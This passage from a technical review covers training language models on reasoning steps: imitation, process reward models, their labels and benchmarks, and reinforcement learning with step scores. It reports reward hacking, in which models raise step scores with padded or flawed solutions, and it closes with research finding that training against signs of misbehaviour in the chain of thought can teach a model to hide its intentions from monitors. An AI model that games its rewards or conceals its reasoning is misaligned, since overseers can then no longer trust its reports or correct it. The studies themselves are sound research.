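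Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for clarity and apparent faithfulness, which are measures of plausibility. Training on long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the best answers in most of the models, but people rated these traces lowest, between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5. The short correct traces scored between 4.5 and 4.9.

### Whether the models used their steps

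There is strong reason to think that models trained on mismatched traces didn't use the traces' content, because it was no help in training. Models trained on correct traces may still use theirs, even if they solve no more mazes, because two models can solve the same number in different ways. Relevant traces also made a difference on word problems once the problems got long.

A model may also use an invalid trace to reach its answer. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, two quantities both equal 21, and the next step should add 18 to one of them. A trace that names the other quantity is invalid, but the result is still 16 (39 modulo 23). The model may have computed its answer this way, in which case the trace would faithfully record faulty reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues say that they didn't measure causal faithfulness.

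Steps can also affect the answer without meaning what they appear to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as state that the model writes and later reads, and that need not match the tokens' meaning in English. Only an intervention test could distinguish such a code from ordinary reasoning, because accuracy after training can be the same for both. The training experiments do establish that a correct answer is poor evidence of correct steps, and that better answers after training on steps don't show that the model uses their content.

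### Results from larger pretrained models

The most surprising maze result, that training on mismatched traces helped, did not carry over to a larger pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in plain English. It solved 99.7% of new mazes after training on paths alone and 98.0% after training on mismatched traces. On mazes with longer corridors, accuracy was 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with paths alone and 76.6% with mismatched traces. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones because mismatched traces still greatly improved on the 1.3% that Qwen scored before fine-tuning. However, training on paths alone also greatly improved on that score. The researchers also note that Qwen may already have learned to solve mazes.

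Pretrained models tolerate many errors in the steps they imitate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. When 70% of the digits in the solutions were replaced at random, accuracy still reached 62.0%, but when all of them were replaced it fell to 2.7%. Shuffling the order of the steps removed the whole gain, leaving accuracy at 56.1%. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of each step. That is plausible for a model that already knows arithmetic and mainly has to learn when to check its work or try another approach. However, they measured the effect of errors in the training data and did not test whether the model's answers depend on the steps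 it writes.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that training on model-written solutions could work better than training on human-written ones, even when the model-written solutions ended in wrong answers. They suggest this is because the text is closer to what the trained model would write itself, and because many of the steps are still correct. Correct final answers mattered much more on Countdown, a number puzzle that the models could hardly solve before training. Three models reached 34% to 38% accuracy after training on solutions with right answers, but 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones.

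Reinforcement learning after imitation can hide the damage from bad examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, put realistic errors into the solutions used to train a model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy after imitation fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Much of that fall may come from wrong final answers, which two of the three types of corrupted data included. Accuracy fell least when the steps were wrong but the final answer was right. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. Training the model to imitate just eight three-line examples with wrong sums before GRPO gave an accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone. In this small model, imitation mainly taught a format, and rewards for correct answers produced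 most of the remaining improvement.

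## Scoring reasoning steps with process reward models

Imitation teaches a model to reproduce steps that someone else supplied. A process reward model judges steps that a model has written itself. Developers usually build one from an ordinary language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small network that gives one number at the end of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

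rₜ = σ( f(x, s₁, …, sₜ) )

Here x is the question, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. If yₜ is the step's label, with 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the usual loss is

−yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)

This is the same loss that module networks use for labelled boxes. An outcome reward model can have the same design, but its labels only record whether the solution ended in the right answer.

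The simplest use of either kind of reward model is best-of-N. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the output. A process reward model gives several scores per solution, so developers need a rule for combining them. Suppose the three steps of one solution score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and those of another score 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99. The first solution wins if the rule is to multiply the scores (0.73 against 0.39) or take the lowest (0.85 against 0.40), but the second wins if the rule is to use only the last score (0.99 against 0.85).

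Best-of-N only selects which solution to show. It doesn't train the model that writes the solutions, so that model computes its answers as before.

### Where the labels come from

A step's label can come from three sources, and they don't measure the same thing:

- A human judgement states whether the step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps.
- A Monte Carlo estimate is the share of continuations from the step that reach the right answer. Another model, or the same one, writes the continuations, and a program compares their answers with the known one.
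- A judgement by another model also concerns correctness, but a large language model reads the solution and marks the steps. This is much cheaper than human labelling, and the labels inherit that model's mistakes.

In the earlier example of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, suppose a solution gives the hypotenuse as 16 cm. A model continues from this step eight times. Six continuations use the correct length of 13 cm anyway and reach the correct perimeter of 30 cm, while two use 16 cm and reach 33 cm. The Monte Carlo estimate is 6/8 = 0.75, whereas a person would label the step 0. A reward model trained on such estimates minimises its loss by giving this false step a score of 0.75. Many developers use a "hard" estimate, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, so the false step is labelled fully correct.

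The step got its high label because six of the eight continuations ignored it and succeeded. If all eight had used the 16, they would all have failed and the label would have been 0. The estimate therefore penalises a false step only to the extent that the continuations rely on it. It also doesn't measure whether a correct step is useful. If six of eight continuations would have succeeded without a superfluous remark, and six still succeed after it, the remark also gets 0.75. A correct step can get 0 if the problem is too hard for the continuing model.

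### Answer errors and reasoning errors

DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and reported two error rates. The answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of solutions with a *right* final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

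One such solution answers a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and correctly answers 12. Checking only the final answer would miss this error, so the researchers had people inspect the steps of 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

For their process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if reaching the right solution would require undoing it. Steps before the mistake were labeled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it were labeled "incorrect", which produced 9,856 labels.

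The table compares a model trained to imitate human solutions with one that started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its answers were correct. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem. Majority voting selects the most common answer. With a reward model, the researchers added up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer, chose the answer with the highest total and showed the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

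| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, training on answers alone produced correct answers almost as often as imitation, but its solutions contained a wrong step far more often. The human raters disagreed a good deal. The reasoning error rates in the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% if only errors found by both raters count, and 31.7% and 18.0% if errors found by either rater count. Imitation has the lower error rate in both cases, but the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% in the last two rows is too small to show that either reward model is better.

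The outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors by a surprising amount. It also scored every step, but each step's label was whether the solution ended correctly, which amounts to a Monte Carlo estimate from a single continuation. Yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and only 77% of the time with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to problems like these, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

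### From human labels to sampled continuations

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had human annotators rate each step of solutions to MATH, a harder set of problems, as good, neutral or bad. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is still a common source of human step labels. The process reward model clearly outperformed the outcome reward model on MATH. Wang, Li and colleagues recount this result in *Math-Shepherd* (2023) and suggest that the two models were so close on GSM8K because its solutions need fewer steps.

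Math-Shepherd replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo estimates. It sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter model continue each solution eight times from every step. This produced step labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd used the hard version of the label and ranked finished solutions by their lowest step score.

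The test was best-of-256. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems for three models that wrote the solutions.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd's advantage over the outcome reward model was smaller, between 0.7 and 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, and that definition works for choosing answers. But a solution with a false step still counts as a success in these figures if its final answer is right, so they don't show how well Math-Shepherd recognises correct steps.

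### Choosing answers and finding errors

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests that directly, using 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A reward model has to find that step or mark the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

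The benchmark also shows how often the assumption behind outcome labels fails. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

A team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models used the benchmark to find out which labels work best. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 column shows the average accuracy on seven sets of problems.

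| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, their own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgement (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, error detection and best-of-8 rank the labels in opposite orders. The reward model trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, even though it had the smallest dataset. Its labels covered only MATH problems, but it also did best on the two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. On best-of-8, it scored below the model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels. None of the four reward models matched a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2.

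The explanation of Zhang and colleagues is that best-of-8 rewards leniency. A reward model that rejects a solution for a false step loses a point if the answer was right. They looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. (The average gives equal weight to the four sets, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the 521 cases.)

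Some process reward models had drifted towards judging final answers rather than steps. In four of the models the team examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, and it decides the rank of these solutions when they are ranked by their lowest score. The best rule for combining step scores also depended on the training labels. The product or the minimum worked best for human and model judgements, but the last score alone worked better for Monte Carlo labels. Each Monte Carlo score already predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. Ten steps scored at 0.75 give a product of 0.06, even though the predicted chance of success was 0.75 at every step.

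Zhang and colleagues got their best results by keeping a solution for training only if the first error was at the same step according to both the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model, which left about 40% of the data. In the triangle example, the step with 16 is correct under the hard Monte Carlo label, but a competent judge rejects it, so the filter removes the solution. With this filter and more data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

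A version with 72 billion parameters scored 69.3 on best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. An outcome reward model of the same size scored almost the same on best-of-8 (68.9) but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. A gain in best-of-N accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

### Reward models that explain their verdicts

Newer reward models often write a critique of a step before they score it. Zheng and colleagues call these generative process reward models in their survey. The critique ends in a "yes" or "no", and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to that of "no". General reasoning models can do this without special training. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini on ProcessBench in early 2025, and it scored 87.9, well above every reward model they had trained. The critique may help a developer find an error, but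 it is itself a chain of thought, and the verdict may not depend on it.

Step scoring has spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents as they reason, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the retrieved text. The survey also lists uses in program code, robotics and agents that operate websites.

Developers are still looking for cheaper labels. Some take them from formal tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle, which can check a step exactly if the step has a formal version. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on the type of output each operation should produce. For reasoning in ordinary prose, human-quality labels still seem hard to replace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which proposes a new way of training reward models,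 reports that Qwen's 2025 process reward model remained the strongest overall on ProcessBench in its comparison, and attributes this to large-scale step supervision. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

### What the scores respond to

A high score should mean that the steps solve the given problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the input to existing reward models and measuring how much the scores changed. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or altered its numbers. They also removed the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the answer.

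Removing the question changed the scores least. Altering the question's numbers had a much larger effect, especially on GSM8K. Removing all the steps and leaving only the answer also changed the scores a lot.

The researchers then used the altered inputs for best-of-8 selection. In the table, a 1-billion-parameter model writes the solutions and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chooses among them. The figures are average accuracy on four sets of math problems, where the small model scores 24.8 without selection.

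| Input to the reward model | Process reward model | Outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps missing | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Another problem's question | 23.2 | 24.0 |

The reward models kept between two thirds and four fifths of their benefit when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and do little to understand the problem. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far, because giving the models the wrong question eliminated the whole benefit, which couldn't happen if they ignored the question. A written solution usually repeats the important figures from the problem, so a reward model can often do without the original. But a solution based on a misreading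 of the problem would probably score too high if its reasoning were consistent. Puduppully and colleagues found such errors in their word problems, where a readable trace with correct arithmetic used the wrong quantity.

The "causality" in the paper's title is the relation between the question and the written solution, and the paper proposes training reward models to check this relation better. Even a perfect check would not show whether the model that wrote the solution used it to reach the answer.

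### Two models with the same text

The formula for the score includes the question x and the steps s₁ to sₜ, but nothing about the model that wrote the steps. If two models write the same steps for the same question, they get the same score, no matter how differently they compute their answers.

In the modular arithmetic task, the stepwise model and the skip-step model both write 18 − 19 and then 96, although the skip-step model ignores its written step. Any process reward model must therefore rate them equally. A generative reward model can't distinguish them either, however careful its critique, because it reads the same text. Uesato and colleagues already cautioned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, except in strictly modular systems.

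Monte Carlo labels are a partial exception because they depend on how the model continues from a step. Suppose the step is changed to 40 − 19 and each model continues from it. The stepwise model always answers 21, so the false step gets a label of 0. The skip-step model always answers 96, so the same false step gets a label of 1. The labels distinguish the two ways of computing, but they give the higher mark to the step that had no influence on the answer. The scores of a reward model trained on these labels again depend only on the text.

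A reward model can still catch an unused step when the text shows that it was unused. The triangle solution states 16 and then adds 13, and a good reward model would mark it down for this contradiction. A correct unused step creates no such contradiction. Choosing solutions by their scores is therefore more likely to remove those that contradict themselves than those whose unused steps are correct.

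On GSM8K, for example, replacing majority voting with an outcome reward model cut the imitation-trained model's reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%, although the model itself had not changed. The model may also have relied more on its steps in the chosen solutions, since reliance may vary between solutions, but Uesato and colleagues had no measurement that could show this.

### Support from a passage as "faithfulness"

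Two methods published in 2026 use reinforcement learning with step rewards that their developers describe in terms of faithfulness. The rewards therefore change the model instead of only selecting among its solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit flaws in such rewards, but this problem is separate from the question of what the rewards measure.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithRL, a training method for small models that answer questions about a supplied passage. A sentence in the chain of thought counts as faithful if the passage supports it. During training, a separate model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with the passage. If the final answer is right, supported sentences get a reward of 1 and unsupported ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain gets −1.

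The method also cuts a chain off at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there. The two chains share a beginning, so a difference in their rewards can be traced to what follows. The method adds a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones, because the model had learned to get rewards by writing supported sentences that added no information.

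Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave answers that the passage supported for 67.4% of questions in NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, but only 6% of its chains were free of unsupported sentences. FaithRL reduced the share of unsupported sentences among correctly answered questions from 21.0% to 7.5%. A different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences in this evaluation, so the improvement isn't just a better fit to HHEM-2.1. Across five datasets, FaithRL also raised answer accuracy from 44.9 to 62.3 F1, while ordinary reinforcement learning on answers lowered it to 38.7.

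These results concern step correctness, judged against the passage. The reward depends only on the passage and the sentence, so it is the same whether or not the sentence led to the answer. If the passage in Bhambri and colleagues' example mentions the Royal Air Force college, FaithRL would reward the sentence about it, even though the correct answer, a museum, doesn't follow from that sentence.

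Nie and colleagues come closer to testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning steps. They remove steps one at a time to find the sentences most relevant to the answer, and among those sentences, the share unsupported by the passage fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. But they use relevance only to choose which sentences to check. The percentages still measure support from the passage, not how much the answer depends on each sentence.

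They also argue that unsupported sentences do harm even when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on such sentences, and the small model got 59.5% of them wrong. This suggests that the sentences often reflected a real misreading of the passage rather than just careless wording. The rate is inflated, though, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that produced the most errors. The small model's original answers were right despite the misreading, so if anything, in these cases the model did not rely on what it had written.

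### Similarity to a reference chain as "faithfulness"

*P2S*, short for Probabilistic Process Supervision, uses no separate reward model. Its "Path Faithfulness Reward" comes from the probabilities of the model in training. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, calculate it as follows:

1. They show the model the question together with the correct answer and have it write several chains. The chain after which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability becomes the reference.
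2. The model answers the question normally, without seeing the answer, and they divide its chain into steps.
3. For each step before the last, they measure how much the chain so far raises the probability that the model would continue with some remaining part of the reference.
4. For the last step, the reward is the log-probability of the correct answer given the whole chain.
5. They average the rewards, with more weight on later steps.

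The reward in the third item is

maxₜ [ log π(sₜ | q, pᵢ) − log π(sₜ | q, masked pᵢ) ]

where π is the model, q is the question, pᵢ is its chain up to step i and sₜ is the reference from its own step t onwards. In the second term, the content of the chain is masked. Suppose the best-matching remainder of the reference has a probability of 0.20 after the real chain and 0.05 after the masked one. The reward is then log 4, or about 1.4.

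Unlike FaithRL's reward, this one depends on the model as well as the text, so two models could write the same chain and get different rewards. If the written steps had no effect on what a model predicts next, its intermediate steps would get no reward. The reward therefore partly reflects whether the model uses the steps it writes.

However, it doesn't establish that the answer depends on the content of the steps. The intermediate rewards are based on the probability of further reference text, and a chain can raise that probability simply by using similar wording. The reference comes from a model that already had the answer, so it may be a justification worked backwards from that answer, like the trigonometry derivation that Barez and colleagues describe.

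The reward for the last step does involve the answer, but it has no masked comparison. During training, P2S compares several chains that the same model wrote for the same question. If the model's answer didn't depend on its steps, the correct answer would be equally probable after every chain, and this part of the reward would favour none of them. Where the answer does depend on the steps, the reward favours the chains that make the correct answer most probable. It therefore uses any dependence that already exists, but it doesn't directly reward the model for increasing it.

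P2S also applies this reward only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. If at least one is right, P2S rewards the answer instead and does not check the reasoning steps that led to it.

Zhong and colleagues tested P2S on medical questions and on DROP, which Gupta and colleagues used for their module networks. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on DROP was 70.7% with the path reward and 68.4% without it. On the medical questions, accuracy was 24.3% with P2S and 22.4% with the same basic training without P2S. Zhong and colleagues scored only the final answers. They did not have people check the steps, and they did not edit chains to see whether the answers changed. The chains grew to about 150 tokens with the path reward, compared with 60 without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra length.

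## Training a model to raise its step scores

Best-of-N uses step scores to choose among solutions from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning uses them as the reward and trains the model to write high-scoring solutions more often, so the scorer's mistakes matter much more. Suppose a process reward model wrongly gives a high score to a kind of false step that appears in one solution in 10,000. In best-of-8, that step would appear among the candidate solutions for fewer than one problem in a thousand. In reinforcement learning, every solution that contains it gets a high reward, which makes the error more likely next time, and after enough rounds it may be common.

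The scorer also tends to become less reliable during training. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scorer learned to judge solutions from a fixed collection, while the model increasingly writes text unlike those solutions. Researchers call the result reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

In an experiment reported in *VeriGate*, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 71.1% on GSM8K when it was rewarded for correct answers, but only 31.2% when the reward was the product of its step scores. The scores came from the process reward model that Zhang and colleagues developed at Alibaba, which is good at finding errors compared with other such models. On one set of problems, the model trained on step scores got fewer than 2% of the answers right, yet that scorer still gave it an average of 0.51.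 Math-Shepherd, which was not used in the training, gave the same kind of solutions 0.03. One solution, to a problem about circles and squares drawn inside each other, had neat numbered steps and got a high score, but it contained a basic error and gave the wrong ratio.

### Sums, averages and minimums

How developers combine the step scores determines which changes to a solution raise its overall score. In the earlier example of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, suppose a model names the Pythagorean theorem, gives the hypotenuse as 13 cm without showing the calculation, and adds up the sides. These steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares three ways the model could change its solution. The harmless remarks, such as "a triangle has three sides", score 0.99 each, and the last row assumes that the scorer doesn't detect the gap.

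| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two harmless remarks added | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Calculation shown, so the middle step scores 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Middle step left out | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing the step scores rewards adding remarks far more than showing the calculation. Averaging them still rewards remarks slightly more. Taking the minimum doesn't reward remarks, so the model can raise its score only by improving its weakest step or leaving that step out.

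Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum to decide how much credit each step gets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

They replace this sum with min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, rₙ). In the original triangle solution, the sums are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.9, so the first step gets the most credit partly because more steps follow it. The minimums are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so the weak step lowers the credit for itself and for the step that led to it.

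This removes the reward for padding, but a false step that the scorer rates highly still earns as much reward as before. The GSM8K result shows that this second problem can be serious by itself. Accuracy collapsed there even though the reward was a product of scores between 0 and 1, which extra steps can't raise either.

DeepSeek decided against process reward models when it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra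 resources in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report describes the developer's own experience and doesn't include a controlled comparison, but the experiments with PROF and VeriGate support the third reason.

### Filtering solutions by their step scores

Rewarding only the answer has a drawback of its own. Ye and colleagues write α for the probability that a model's reasoning is valid and ε for the chance that invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

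α + ε(1 − α)

A model that reasons validly half the time, and reaches the right answer by luck in a fifth of the other cases, scores 0.6. Training can raise this score by improving the reasoning or by making lucky answers more common. In one of their examples, a model has to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It begins by weighing the first two against the last two, which wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine. It still gives the correct minimum number of weighings, two, and gets the full reward.

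Their method, PROF, uses step scores to choose the solutions that the model learns from:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. A process reward model scores the steps. Each solution gets its average score, minus a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
3. Among the correct solutions, PROF keeps those with the highest averages. Among the incorrect ones, it keeps either those with the lowest averages or a random selection. It balances the two groups as far as possible.
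4. GRPO trains the model on these solutions, and the reward depends only on the answer.

PROF ranks correct and incorrect solutions separately because an incorrect solution often contains many correct steps and so has a high average step score. When the researchers ranked all solutions together, the filter removed too many of the incorrect ones.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems. "Blended" means the researchers added the average step score to the reward for the answer.

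| Model | Answer reward | Blended reward | PROF, correct solutions filtered | PROF, both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Blending did worse than ignoring the steps. In the runs that Ye and colleagues plotted, solutions kept getting longer as the model raised its average step score with wordy, repetitive steps, much as in the triangle example. Blending hurt Llama most, probably because its writing differs most from the Qwen solutions on which the scorer was developed. In each comparison, the better of PROF's two versions beat the answer reward by 2 to 3 points, but with Llama, the version that filtered both groups did slightly worse.

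The evidence that PROF improves the reasoning is weaker. According to a Claude model that checked the solutions, 26.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions contained flawed reasoning before training. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, somewhat more than the 50% or so that discarding half at random would have removed. The share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning was 8% after training with the answer reward and 6% after training with PROF. Most of the drop from 26.3% therefore seems to have come from training on answers, although the audits before and after training used different samples.

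Ye and colleagues also sampled continuations from each step, and those from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often. Like Monte Carlo labels, this test measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate restricts step scores to problems where answers provide no guidance. In GRPO, the strength of the push towards or away from a solution is its advantage:

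(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If every solution to a problem is wrong, as often happens, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts. On the MATH training problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong for 45.6% of problems at the start and for 39.9% after one pass through the data.

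VeriGate uses the step scores only for those problems. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses only the answers, much as P2S does. When it uses step scores, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the scores from that step onwards, then subtracts the average of these sums for the problem and divides by their standard deviation.

The researchers prove that this blocks one kind of reward hacking. A writing habit that adds the same amount to every sum for a problem, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. The proof doesn't cover padding. In a solution with ten steps that each score 0.9, the first step gets a sum of 9, compared with 4.5 in a solution with five such steps. If both solutions are in the same group, the longer one's early steps get more credit, although none of its steps is better. Cheng and colleagues criticised sums for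 this weakness.

Comparing versions with and without the restriction, or gate, shows how much it matters. The averages here cover six sets of maths problems.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, ordinary GRPO | 24.8 | 71.1 |
| Answers only, an improved version called Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | 71.8 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0 | 31.2 |
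| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7 | 71.0 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, no gate | 21.7 | 67.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 72.1 |

With the gate, even the product of step scores does about as well as the better answer-only method. VeriGate's more elaborate way of giving credit adds another point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements, one of which is a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on a set of competition problems. In percentage points, the average gain over ordinary GRPO is 3.0 for this model and 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters.

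On the problems the models almost never solved, VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 with the training scorer and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd. The model trained on the product scored only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, so VeriGate's scores depend less on the quirks of one scorer. But both models were right less than 2% of the time on these problems, and nobody checked the steps by hand.

### Exact step rewards in a small model

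Reward hacking might be less of a problem if a program, rather than a learned scorer, checked the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tried this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the step-by-step calculations in the dataset's reference solutions. They penalized chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference and mixed the step reward with a reward for the answer in different proportions. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's reasoning on 45 questions was valid.

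| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy | Valid traces | Average difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

In Palandye and colleagues' experiments, step rewards alone gave the most correct answers but the least valid traces. They claim in their abstract that these rewards led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, the reverse of what their figures show. The model often repeated steps or contradicted itself in its long chains. The reward gave credit for each matching calculation but did not require the steps to fit together.

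The most accurate run gave the answer no weight of its own, but its reward for matching calculations also rewarded correct answers, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. The differences in validity come from a few traces, with about 10 of 45 valid under step rewards and 18 of 45 under answer rewards. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison suggests that a small model can learn more from frequent feedback, but that checking each step exactly doesn't guarantee a coherent chain.

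### Whether to grade the chain of thought at all

These methods all let the content of the chain of thought influence training. Ye and colleagues think developers who want sound reasoning need some of this influence, because a reward for answers doesn't distinguish good reasoning from luck. Palandye and colleagues likewise recommend supervising both the steps and the answer.

Other researchers don't want graders to score the chain of thought during training, because developers read it to find out what a model intends to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this monitoring a fragile opportunity for safety and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*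 (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that training against signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

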